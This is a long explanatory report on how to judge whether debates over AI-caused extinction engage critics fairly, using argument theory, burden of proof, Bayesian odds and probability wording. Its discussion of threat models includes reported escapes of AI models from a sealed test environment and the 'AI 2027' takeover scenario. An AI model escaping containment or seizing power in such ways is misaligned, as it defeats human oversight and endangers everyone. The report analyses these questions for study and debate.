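# How to judge whether a debate about AI catastrophe engages its critics adequately

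## The dispute over AI catastrophe and the terms needed to judge it

In this report, "AI catastrophe" means human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, caused by artificial intelligence. Advocates argue that the risk is substantial, and their estimates run from a few percent to near certainty. Critics argue that the case for substantial risk fails, or that advocates overstate it. The idea is decades old, but it returned to the headlines in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) reports that Coxon accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and that dozens of members of the US Congress soon called for action. Advocates and critics often accuse each other of not engaging. To judge whether these accusations are fair, a reader needs to understand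 the argument itself and a few terms from law, logic and probability.

### The argument in two premises

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, analyse the case for catastrophe in a very short form:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

Anyone who accepts both premises has to accept that AI will destroy humanity, so a critic must deny or doubt at least one of them. Most advocates assign each premise a probability short of certainty, so the argument yields a probability of destruction.

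Cappelen and colleagues use "destroy" to mean extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. This definition excludes a world in which AI systems hold political power but let people run their private lives, which could still count as an AI catastrophe in the sense given above. They also consider the next few thousand years, while much of the public argument is about the next ten.

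Their method is to ask how humanity might survive. They find four main "survival stories", two for each premise.

In a technical plateau, the science proves too hard and AI never becomes powerful enough to threaten humanity. The arguments against this scenario include the steady gains from larger models and the prospect of AI systems that improve AI systems. Superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) may also be unnecessary for catastrophe, since millions of human-level systems running the economy and the weapons could be dangerous enough. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the dangerous research. Governments would have to agree on the danger and then hold back from a race that each of them wants to win. Accidents might push them into a ban, as the Hindenburg disaster ended airship travel, but cars remain legal even though they kill over a million people a year.

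In the other two stories, AI becomes extremely powerful. In the alignment story, the systems' goals give them no reason to destroy humanity; indifference would be enough. The paper gives two reasons to doubt that this will last. AI systems and people would compete for scarce resources and control, and companies would keep building systems that do care about human affairs. In the oversight story, people reliably detect and disable any system that means harm, but every safeguard has some chance of failing, and small chances add up over thousands of years.

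Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so the probability of destruction is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each story has a 50% chance of success, the probability of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. It is about 66% if each has a 10% chance of success, and one in ten thousand if each has a 90% chance. The calculation doesn't show which inputs are right, and it depends on the list being complete. A fifth, independent safeguard with a 50% chance of success would cut 6.25% to about 3%. Still, to do the calculation, a person who says "it won't happen" has to say which story they are relying on, and how heavily.

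The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned of extinction for many years, makes a fuller case in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025). *The Problem* makes five claims: AI has no ceiling at the human level; superintelligent AI is very likely to pursue goals; those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones; building such a system would be lethally dangerous; and a sufficiently aggressive policy could avert the catastrophe. The first claim supports premise one, and the next three develop premise two, which requires most of the reasoning.

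### Where critics attack, and who they are

Some critics dispute premise one. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in the blogger Scott Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. If so, growing more intelligent may not lead to unlimited power. Another objection to premise one, that the present kind of AI is about to stall, has quickly become less plausible. GPT-3 could not reliably add one trophy to two trophies on a table, but by October 2026, as Alexander points out, an internal OpenAI model had solved Navier–Stokes, a famous open problem about the equations of fluid flow.

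The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) makes a different objection in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He accepts that machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually, but doubts that even a superintelligence with a motive to take over could annihilate humanity, and he thinks advocates have not explained how it would. On an ordinary reading, this objection targets premise two. But Cappelen and colleagues define "extremely powerful" as having the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival. On that definition, a superintelligence that lacked the means would not be extremely powerful, so the same objection counts against premise one. Two people could easily accuse each other of dodging the objection when they disagree only about which premise it targets.

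The best-known advocates in 2025 and 2026 include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) collects some of the estimates. Hinton has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 50%. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, has spoken of a 50/50 chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who also left OpenAI, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. According to *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), Alexander's own estimate has ranged from one in five to one in three. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gives more than 10% within the next decade. These estimates are not directly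 comparable because they cover different events over different periods, and Christiano's is conditional on AI reaching human level.

Concern about AI catastrophe extends beyond well-known figures. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, over half of whom gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development (Fortune, 2026).

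Critics are a more mixed group, so an answer to one may not address another's objections. Besides Pinker and Marcus, they include Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and says he isn't worried, and the technology writer Paris Marx, whose sceptical essay the news site Zeteo paired with Soares (2026), *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*. Marcus thinks that AI is already doing harm and that its makers are guilty of hubris. The founders of the AI company Mechanize are also critics, and they are building the technology themselves.

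Both camps complain that the other side fails to engage. Alexander tells Pinker that he has had "a surprising amount of trouble conveying this argument to you", meaning the argument that each generation of models is more intelligent than the last and that models will at some point pass human level. Marcus writes that he has "never, ever seen anyone from that world address" the step from superintelligence to annihilation "with nuance and sophistication". He then discusses Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the best attempt he knows, so his complaint is that the attempt is poor, not that nobody has tried.

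Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), writing for Mechanize, make a different complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They say they want to engage, but find "no standard argument to respond to". This is partly right. MIRI had posted the document with its five points on its website about nine months earlier, so they had a text to answer, but it doesn't represent every advocate's views.

### Who owes what to whom

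Much of the vocabulary for judging such complaints comes from the courtroom. A *presumption* is a claim that stands until someone gives sufficient reason against it. For instance, a critic might presume that humanity will survive AI because it has survived every other technology. The *burden of proof* is a party's duty to support a claim adequately or lose the point. It usually falls on whoever makes the claim, but people argue about who bears it. Cappelen and colleagues say openly that their focus on survival puts the burden on sceptics, who then have to explain how humanity survives.

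Lawyers divide this burden in two. The *burden of production* is the duty to bring enough evidence to make an issue worth discussing, and an advocate could try to meet it with the survey of 1,580 researchers. The *burden of persuasion* is the duty to have the stronger case, by the agreed standard, when the discussion ends. MIRI takes on a heavy burden of persuasion when it calls extinction "the expected outcome" of building superintelligence with anything like present methods, and a survey would fall far short of meeting it.

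The *standard of proof* is how strong the support for a claim must be. American criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil claim usually needs only to be more likely true than not. A legislature might demand less proof to fund safety research than to ban a technology. This standard is easy to confuse with a probability stated in the claim itself. Hubinger claims that the risk exceeds 10%. Under the "more likely than not" standard, Hubinger needs to show that this claim is probably correct, not that catastrophe is more likely than survival.

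A *dialectical obligation* is anything a party owes the other side in a discussion, such as a definition, a reason or an answer to an objection. Benthall (2026) takes its title, *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, from a phrase by Samuel Marks, and asks him which outcomes are similarly bad to extinction. The question is sarcastic but fair, and anyone who uses the phrase has a dialectical obligation to answer it.

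Two kinds of objection call for different replies. A *rebutting objection* is a reason to think that a conclusion is false, for example that governments will ban dangerous AI in time to prevent a catastrophe. An *undercutting objection* is a reason to think that an argument fails to support its conclusion, which may still be true. Marcus's point about the missing route to annihilation is an undercutting objection. An advocate can answer it by supplying the route or by showing that the argument doesn't need one. If the advocate can do neither, the argument is weakened, but this doesn't show that humanity is safe. The title of Marcus's essay makes the stronger claim that AI will not kill everyone by 2030, which requires further reasons. He offers some, including that machines are neither superintelligent yet nor trying to take over.

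### Weighing evidence with odds

Probability gives a way to say how far a piece of evidence should move someone. It is easiest to work in odds, where a 10% chance is 1 to 9. *Prior odds* are the odds a person gives before seeing some observation, and *posterior odds* are the odds afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is how probable the observation is if one hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival is true. Bayes' rule connects them:

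posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader gives AI catastrophe a 10% chance this century, then hears that AI models have escaped from a sealed test environment, as two OpenAI models reportedly did in 2026. To use invented figures, she thinks such an escape is 60% likely if the world is heading for catastrophe and 20% likely if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 3, so her odds of catastrophe rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a probability of 25%.

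A second reader agrees with her about how strong the escape is as evidence but starts at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. He ends at 3 to 99, just under 3%. Both have responded properly to the same evidence and are still far apart, so she would be wrong to say that he has ignored it. A third reader thinks escapes are equally likely whether or not the world is safe, so his likelihood ratio is 1 and his estimate doesn't change. More reports of escapes won't change it either. To persuade him, she has to argue that escapes would be rarer if the world were safe.

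### Truth, argument and action

People in this dispute often conflate three questions: whether a claim is true, whether a party has argued well for it, and what to do in the meantime. If Marcus is right that nobody has properly explained the last step, that is a flaw in the advocates' argument and lowers the support for their claim, but it does not show that the claim is false.

Talk of motives confuses the dispute further. Ough reports that Elon Musk called the reaction to Coxon's resignation a "psy op", and that the researcher Parker Thayer traced links between Coxon's supporters and funders who have invested in Anthropic. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, treats the extinction story as one that the AI industry has imposed. Such facts can help readers judge how far to trust a witness, for example about what Anthropic's staff privately believe, but they don't show whether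 either premise is true. Alexander answers that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic existed. That is good evidence that Amodei is sincere, but he could still be wrong. Alexander also mentions that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company, which is no better as an argument than Thayer's list of funders.

What to do meanwhile depends on the stakes and the downsides of acting, as well as on probability. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he did not know how worried to be. With stakes this high, he wanted as many people as possible thinking about the question. He estimates that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight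 million. This calculation doesn't require a settled view of the total risk, but it does assume that the work would achieve that reduction.

Some criticisms concern the effects of warning about AI catastrophe. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons, and Marcus says it has brought the AI companies billions in investment. Both could be right even if the danger is real, so their criticisms do not refute someone who warns of it. More evidence of danger would not answer those criticisms either.

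A judge of an exchange first settles what the claim is and who has to prove it, then tracks that burden as the argument develops. Before scoring the exchange, the judge also considers how fairly each side states the other's case, which objections need an answer, whether any charge that a position is unfalsifiable (that no observation could count against it) is justified, and whether both sides meet the same standard.

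## Making vague claims precise enough to answer

Jacob Coxon's charge that the AI companies are "gambling with our lives" is hard to answer because it is unclear what he is asserting. He could mean that they are running a small risk of killing everyone, or a large risk of killing some people, or only that they are careless. Evan Hubinger was much more specific soon afterwards, when he estimated a chance above 10% that AI causes human extinction within the next decade. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports both statements as part of one round of "AI doomsaying". But a critic with good evidence against Hubinger's figure hasn't yet answered Coxon, and Coxon can't fairly complain until he says what he meant.

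Franzen's own position has the same problem. He says in his headline that he isn't worried about AI killing us all, but in his one-sentence summary he says only that he worries about that less than he worries about people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill each other. Someone could agree with the summary and still accept Hubinger's figure.

### What each side owes

The Dutch argumentation theorists van Eemeren and Grootendorst treat a discussion as a joint attempt to resolve a difference of opinion. They require speakers to make clear to listeners both what they are claiming and what kind of move they are making, such as an assertion or a promise. Their language-use rule, which *Evaluating Unclarity In Judicial Decisions* (2002) applies to the reasoning of courts, requires parties to avoid wording that is "insufficiently clear or confusingly ambiguous" and to interpret the other party's wording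 as carefully and accurately as possible, though they can fail to do either without meaning to.

The second half of the rule requires anyone who objects that a claim is vague to do more than say so. They should name at least two readings, explain why the answer differs between them, and then answer the one the speaker picks. A critic who seizes on the silliest reading also breaks the rule.

The Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess worked out what it means to make a statement more precise. He starts from its plausible interpretations, which are the statements that many people, in many situations, would treat as meaning the same thing. A new statement is more precise than the old one if it allows only readings that the old one allowed and excludes at least one of them. With I(T) for the set of plausible interpretations of a statement T:

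T₁ is more precise than T₀ if and only if I(T₁) is a proper subset of I(T₀)

"AI could kill everyone" could be made more precise as, for example, "It is not impossible that AI will kill everyone" or "There is a more than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone by September 2036". The second version is still ambiguous, because "AI will kill" might cover only a system pursuing its own goals, or might also include a terrorist who uses AI to design a pathogen.

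Both versions are more precise than the slogan, but neither is more precise than the other, so asking a speaker to be more precise doesn't by itself favour a bolder or a more modest claim. The definition also helps to distinguish a clarification from a change of subject. Someone who explains that "kill everyone" meant "put everyone out of work" has changed the subject, because they have added a reading instead of removing some. Plausible interpretations depend on how people use words, so a speaker's private intention doesn't settle what the audience understood.

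### What people hear in "could" and "likely"

Words for probability cause much of this trouble. Sherman Kent, who worked on the US government's National Intelligence Estimates, recalls the classic case in *Words of Estimative Probability*. In March 1951, an estimate described a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year as "a serious possibility". A senior State Department official asked Kent what odds that meant, and he said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board that had approved the wording. They had agreed on the phrase despite putting the odds of an attack anywhere from 20% to 80%.

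Kent and a colleague drew up a scale to prevent this. Their first version had eleven grades, but they soon decided the evidence could never justify such fine distinctions. The second had five: "almost certain" (93% ± 6 points), "probable" (75% ± 12), "chances about even" (50% ± 10), "probably not" (30% ± 10) and "almost certainly not" (7% ± 5). "Likely" counted as a synonym of "probable". Kent reserved "possible" for important events whose odds an analyst couldn't estimate, and he didn't want anyone to modify it with words like "serious" or "distinct".

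Ordinary words for probability suit this dispute badly. Geoffrey Hinton has suggested a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years. On Kent's scale, that is "almost certainly not", and few people would guess from that phrase that he was giving a warning.

A later survey, in the CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions*, asked analysts and policy readers what odds they attached to various expressions. The table gives each group's most frequent answer and the share of the group who answered within 10 points of it.

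| Expression | Analysts | Share within 10 points | Policy readers | Share within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Might | 50% | 66% | 50% | 59% |
| Could | 50% | 60% | 50% | 56% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% | 50% | 51% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% | 70% | 55% |
| Believe | 70% | 55% | 70% | 54% |

Kent listed "could" as a synonym of "possible", without attaching odds to it. The most common reading of "could" in the survey was a 50% chance, and over two-fifths of the policy readers chose a figure more than 10 percentage points away from that. An advocate who writes "AI could kill everyone", meaning only that nobody can rule it out, may therefore leave some officials thinking the chance is about 50%. The effect may be weaker for extinction than for the usual subjects of intelligence reports, since people may take "could" to mean lower odds when the event seems outlandish.

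A number makes only part of a claim precise. Bensinger and colleagues quote Hinton's 10% alongside his remark in April 2024 that the risk "of the existential threat" is more than 50%. The 10% figure has a stated outcome and deadline, but the 50% figure has no deadline, and "existential threat" may cover more than extinction. A reader therefore can't tell whether Hinton was answering the same question both times.

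### From a slogan to a claim

The remedy for a vague claim is to list the readings that an ordinary listener would recognise, ask the speaker to choose one, and fix its outcome, date, conditions and probability. The speaker then has to keep to that reading or say openly that it has changed. If the speaker is unavailable, the judge takes the reading that best fits the rest of the text and says so.

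"AI could kill everyone" has at least five readings, and the evidence each one needs is different.

| Reading | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| It is not impossible that AI will kill everyone. | A coherent story that breaks no known law of nature |
| A superintelligent system that wanted to kill everyone would be able to. | A route from the system's abilities to everyone's death, including how it overcomes resistance and reaches remote survivors |
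| There is a more than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone by September 2036. | Estimates of how soon dangerous systems will arrive, how likely they are to have lethal goals, and how likely defences are to fail |
| AI will more likely than not kill everyone this century. | The same estimates over a longer period, with reasons strong enough to leave humanity less than an even chance |
| AI is nearly certain to kill everyone if someone builds superintelligence with current methods. | Reasons why current methods would fail almost every time, and why the failure would kill everyone |

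The first reading is so weak that hardly anyone disputes it, and it supports little beyond further thought. Gary Marcus challenges the second when he asks how a superintelligence would cause a catastrophe. One published answer is the "AI 2027" scenario, co-written by Scott Alexander, which Pinker quotes at the start of his reply to Alexander. In it, an AI system secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030, triggers them with a chemical spray and hunts down the survivors with drones. If the steps hold up, the scenario supports the second reading. It gives much less support to the third, because every added detail makes that particular scenario less likely. But a critic who finds a flaw in the scenario hasn't shown that the total risk is below 10%, since there may be other routes to catastrophe.

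The third reading needs numbers. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 60% chance of superintelligence by 2036, a 40% chance that it has lethal goals if it arrives, and a 50% chance that it succeeds if it has them. The result is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 12%, which narrowly supports Hubinger's claim. If the first figure is 40% instead, the result is 8%, which doesn't support it. The two sides can now see that they disagree about timing and can look for evidence on that.

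The last reading sounds the most extreme, but it can be defended without evidence about when, or whether, anyone will build superintelligence. A critic who replies that superintelligence is a century away therefore does not dispute it. Someone could be 95% sure of extinction if superintelligence arrives by current methods, and give only a 10% chance that it arrives that way by 2036. If there is no other route to extinction, the ten-year risk is 0.95 × 0.10, or 9.5%, which is lower than Hubinger's.

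Bensinger and colleagues call extinction "the expected outcome", but they don't say how probable an "expected" outcome is. In the CIA survey, analysts most often took "expect" to mean 80%, which is high but well short of near certainty. Bensinger and colleagues also say that laboratories are building technology that is "likely to cause human extinction". On a natural reading, this is a different claim, because it is true only if the laboratories are likely to succeed. A critic can fairly ask which of the two claims they are making.

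A precise claim defines the outcome as carefully as the odds. The survey of AI researchers that Alexander cites combined extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" in a single question. An advocate can cite the answers as evidence for AI catastrophe in the broad sense, but not for any of the five readings above, because some respondents may have been thinking mostly of disempowerment.

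Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that popular claims about superintelligence combine a view about direction with a view about speed and scale. A critic may accept that AI systems will one day do most of the work of building better AI systems, but doubt that this will happen within a few years. Unless both parties separate the two claims, the critic will seem to reject both, and evidence that AI is heading in this direction will seem to prove that it will get there soon.

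### Holding the speaker to the choice

People slide from one reading of a claim to another, sometimes without noticing. The philosopher Shackel (2005), in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, named this pattern after the motte-and-bailey, a type of medieval castle. The motte was a stone tower on a mound, safe but dank, and the bailey was the pleasant land around it, which was hard to defend. The occupants withdrew to the motte under heavy attack and returned to the bailey when the attackers gave up. In an argument, the bailey is the bold claim that a speaker wants to make, and the motte is the modest one that the speaker can defend.

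Alexander helped popularize the term "motte and bailey" on his blog. His example in *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014) is the claim that reality is socially constructed. It sounds radical, but it can mean simply that culture affects perception, so that one person sees a shade as blue and another sees it as green. *a motte and bailey ambiguity* (2016) treats the switch between the radical and uncontroversial meanings as mostly equivocation, and "AI could kill everyone" is very easy to equivocate about. An advocate predicts extinction, responds to a challenge by asking whether the critic can rule it out, and then goes back to predicting extinction. A critic can do the same by saying there is no serious danger, retreating under pressure to the point that today's models make silly mistakes, and later telling legislators that they have nothing to worry about.

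The accusation is easy to abuse. To justify it, a judge has to find the same speaker asserting the bold claim, defending only the modest one, and then relying on the bold one again. A speaker who retreats to the modest claim and stays there has conceded a point. Hubinger's 10% and MIRI's "expected outcome" are different claims by different people, so neither is at fault for the difference. But someone who holds MIRI's view and defends it by arguing for Hubinger's has switched claims.

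In MIRI's document, Bensinger and colleagues quote a statement, widely endorsed by senior researchers, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They then say that they themselves expect extinction. The signatures support only the first claim, but Bensinger and colleagues present the second as their own belief and argue for it separately, so critics can't fairly accuse them of using the signatures to support it. That criticism would be fair against anyone who offered the list of signatories as proof that extinction is the expected outcome.

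In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) stands by his claim that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous", beginning with the AI that turns our bodies into paperclips. Even if most scenarios are preposterous, one of the others could carry nearly all the risk. Pinker may mean only that many published stories are silly, which an advocate can accept. If he means that the risk is negligible, he needs an argument about the scenarios that aren't silly.

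Shackel overstates when he calls the diagnosis "invariably fatal" to a doctrine. It shows that the arguments for the modest claim don't support the bold one, which may have arguments of its own. Switching between the two claims can also protect a claim from refutation. According to *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms*, a skilled pseudoscientist may exploit his own equivocations to accuse critics of misrepresenting him. A written record of which claim the speaker chose makes this much harder.

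### Two claims that critics make

The critic's claim that "we will muddle through" is as vague as any advocate's slogan. It could mean that some people will survive whatever AI does. That is compatible with billions of deaths and a permanent loss of human control, so a critic who means only this hasn't denied that an AI catastrophe will happen. It could also mean that humanity will keep control by ordinary means, such as fixing faults and passing laws after accidents. A critic who means this needs evidence that small failures will come before a fatal one, and that people will have time to react to them. Or it could mean that nothing catastrophic will happen before some date, in which case the critic should name the date and say how sure they are.

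*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the second reading more specific. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world but were still "normal" technologies, and they reject the view of AI as a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. An advocate can now dispute the specific claim that AI systems are staying as passive as electricity.

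*Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) makes a narrower claim. Today's AI agents are far more capable than they are reliable, and Skorburg thinks this gap protects people against a sudden AI takeover "for now" but won't last forever. The claim has an outcome and a condition, but to complete it, Skorburg would need a measure of reliability and a level at which the protection ends. An advocate could accept the whole claim and still put the chance of catastrophe this century at 30%.

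The other claim, that intelligence is not one quantity, can mean at least two things. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, means it as a point about measurement. Lengths add up, so one plank can be twice as long as another. IQ scores only place people relative to an average, so a person who scores 140 doesn't have twice the intelligence of one who scores 70. Brock compares IQ scores to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which one scratches which. The step from topaz to corundum roughly doubles the hardness, while the next step, from corundum to diamond, roughly quadruples it.

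Brock may be right about all of this, but it doesn't undermine most advocates' case. It does count against anyone who extrapolates intelligence along a straight line, as some forecasters do. The claim that AI will surpass people requires only a ranking, like the one that puts diamond above topaz because diamond scratches it. Alexander says he needs only the everyday sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3.

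The stronger reading is that there isn't even a single ranking, because a system can be better at some things and worse at others. The philosopher Tim Crane takes a view like this in an interview with Arnold (2026), *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, asks, "Smarter at what?" Alexander replies that abilities tend to rise together, in animals and across generations of AI models, so that the models best at translation are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events. That is a reason to expect broad improvement, but it doesn't show that every ability needed for a takeover will improve at the same rate. Both sides would do better to drop the word "intelligence", list those abilities, such as planning over months, deceiving people and running laboratories, and then argue about when AI systems will have them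 all.

### When a demand for precision is unfair

Some ideas are too new to make precise, and Naess saw the drawbacks of trying too early. In *Some conclusions* (Naess 2005), he admits that his precise answers to large philosophical questions depend on more or less arbitrary choices and leave out some of what made the questions worth asking. A researcher who first suspects a new kind of danger may have no idea how likely it is, and a forced number would mislead. Kent's rule allows the researcher to say only that the danger is possible.

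The excuse applies only if the speaker stops there. Someone who asks for a global ban, or who tells a government that no action is needed, is relying on a claim about the size of the risk and should state it. Even then, a range is enough, and the speaker can often specify the outcome and the conditions without giving the odds.

A related complaint is that the numbers are bogus. Robbins quotes Pinker, who described Alexander's estimates as "moods with decimal points". This is a fair warning about some figures. A person who says 5% may mean only "I can't rule it out", and should be able to explain why they didn't say 0.1%. But even when a number is poor evidence for a claim, it can be useful because it commits the speaker to something specific. Pinker can dispute "one in five" far more easily than "a real danger".

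Demands for precision can also be a way to stall. According to Brock, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected some 70 expert definitions of intelligence, and no two quite agreed. If advocates had to wait for an agreed definition, a critic would never have to answer them. Such demands can go on indefinitely because, on Naess's account, almost any statement has more than one plausible interpretation, so a critic can nearly always ask for more precision. The language-use rule limits these demands because it forbids only wording that is *insufficiently* clear, and how much clarity is sufficient depends on the disagreement.

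A judge can test a demand for a definition by asking whether the objector would answer the claim's remaining readings differently. Robbins argues that the arithmetic of risk is nonsense without a definition of the machine, or of "superintelligence". That demand is fair against the claim that superintelligence built with current methods would almost certainly kill everyone, since nobody can tell when the condition is met without knowing what counts as superintelligence. It has much less force against Hubinger's claim, because everyone's death is a clear outcome that a forecaster can put odds on without a theory of intelligence.

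## Deciding which side has to prove its case

Two people who agree on exactly what claim they are debating may still disagree about who has to support it. A critic says that the advocate is predicting the end of the world and ought to prove it, while the advocate answers that AI companies are putting everyone at risk and should have to show otherwise. Both want the presumption because the side that has it wins if nobody produces evidence. Formal models can track how the burden of proof shifts during an exchange, but someone has to decide where it starts. Philosophers have proposed several ways to decide, which give different answers about AI.

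### Where the burden lies before anyone has argued

Most modern theories of presumption start from Richard Whately, an English churchman who added the subject to the third edition of his *Elements of Rhetoric* in 1830. Whately meant that a view with a presumption in its favour stands by default and its opponents have to make the case against it, not that it has "a preponderance of probability in its favour". *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation* (Godden and Walton, 2007) lists his examples, which include the innocence of an accused person, a possessor's right to their property, and every existing institution.

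It is hard to tell which side of the AI dispute a presumption in favour of existing arrangements supports. Companies are generally free to build more powerful AI, so a ban would change an existing arrangement. But human control of the world is a much older arrangement, and superintelligence might end it. Whately thought common sense would show where the presumption lies, but Godden and Walton object that he never explains what justifies one. Walker's *Whately on Presumption and Burden of Proof* is harsher, calling the system arbitrary and saying it served to justify Whately's own religious beliefs. The logician Alfred Sidgwick pointed out in 1884 that nobody can enforce rules about who must prove what in ordinary argument, as a court can in a trial. If the burden is put on the wrong person, the only consequence is that the claim goes untested and the audience stays unconvinced.

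The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit (1983) gave presumptions a more practical job. On her account, as Godden and Walton explain it, a presumption is a rule for people who have to act on a question but lack the evidence to answer it. The reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If P holds, presume Q, unless there is sufficient evidence against Q.
2. P holds.
3. So, presume Q.

The conclusion is only that people should proceed as if Q were true, not that it is true. For example, a court may presume that someone who vanished many years ago is dead so that the family can settle the estate, even though nobody has learned what happened. A minister who must decide this month whether to license an AI system may need a rule like this, but a blogger with no decision to make can suspend judgement. The need to decide doesn't show which way to decide, so the rule requires its own justification,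 which may be evidential, moral or procedural. Someone who argues "We don't know whether it's dangerous, and we can't wait, so let's carry on" hasn't given that justification, and neither has someone who uses the same reasoning to argue for stopping.

A burden of proof can also come from what a speaker is doing. Kauffeld (1997), in *Presumptions and the Distribution of Argumentative Burdens*, finds that accusing and proposing bring different duties of proof, and warns against applying legal presumptions to policy debates. Jacob Coxon accused the AI companies of gambling with people's lives, and an accuser owes the accused evidence about what they did. Someone who proposes a licensing scheme owes listeners a reason to think it would work. *Burdens of Proposing* extends this duty to people who put forward an option without recommending it as the one to adopt. By the same reasoning, a company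 that announces a plan to build superintelligence is making a proposal and also has a burden of proof.

Kauffeld also argues that we presume someone has done something because they would rather do it than face blame. The public may presume for this reason that a company has tested its new model for dangers. Godden and Walton reply with the case of a soldier who has a duty to raise the flag at dawn but tends to sleep in. His superiors are entitled to expect him to raise it, but they would be unwise to count on it. Similarly, a critic who says that no company would release a lethal system needs evidence that companies are reliable, not just that they have a duty to be.

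### When one side may carry more

The theories described so far allow one side to start with an advantage. Dare and Kingsbury (2008), in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, think this is legitimate much less often than people suppose. They accept it where truth isn't the main aim. Criminal courts put the burden on the prosecution to protect the rights of the accused, and debating societies let a bad argument stand until the other team rebuts it because the debate is a test of skill. In a discussion that aims at truth, they argue, everyone generally has to support their own claims, and no view wins by default.

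The history of ulcer treatment shows the risk of treating an established theory as the default. In the early 1980s, doctors believed that stomach acid caused ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began reporting in 1983 that a bacterium was involved, but the profession still treated acid as the default explanation. The US National Institutes of Health didn't accept antibiotics as the standard treatment for ulcers linked to the bacterium until 1994. Defenders of an established theory often have less work to do because other people have already gathered the evidence, but the consensus isn't evidence in itself.

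This principle needs a limit. *On the Normativity of Presumptions* (Godden, 2022) quotes the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who points out that if every claim needed support from a further claim, nobody could ever make a case. Both sides in the AI dispute therefore have to take some things for granted, such as published test scores that neither has reason to doubt, but they can't assume the claim they disagree about.

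Dare and Kingsbury accept unequal burdens of proof where safety is at stake. If a handyman's ladder is too short to reach the upstairs gutters and the householder offers another, the householder has to show that it is safe, because "better a hundred gutters go uncleaned than one gutter-cleaner falls". Dare and Kingsbury also accept unequal burdens in the unusual cases where they help people find the truth. Taxpayers have to prove their income because they keep the records, and buyers of used cars have to look for faults because sellers have a motive to hide them. An AI company is like both the taxpayer and the seller, since it knows most about its own systems and has a reason to keep bad results quiet. This is a good argument for making companies disclose their tests and for letting outsiders check them.

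The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford (2007) also think that people have borrowed too much from the law, a complaint that *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) recounts and disputes. A court has to reach a verdict, so it needs a threshold. In many discussions, people only become more or less confident, and no threshold matters. Where there is a decision to make, the threshold can come from the costs of the two possible mistakes. With p for the probability that a claim is true, someone should act on it when:

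p ÷ (1 − p) > cost of acting if it is false ÷ cost of not acting if it is true

Suppose convicting one innocent person is as bad as acquitting a hundred guilty ones. A court should then convict only if the odds of guilt are better than 100 to 1, a probability just above 99%. Likewise, if a fall is as bad as leaving the gutters dirty a hundred times, the handyman should climb only if he is more than 99% sure of the ladder, so he can reasonably refuse to climb it even if he thinks it is probably safe.

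A judge has to ask what the debate is for. If the parties want to know how likely AI catastrophe is, each has to support its own estimate. If they want to decide what to do, the burden of proof depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do, and it may be heavier for one side.

### Four rival presumptions about AI

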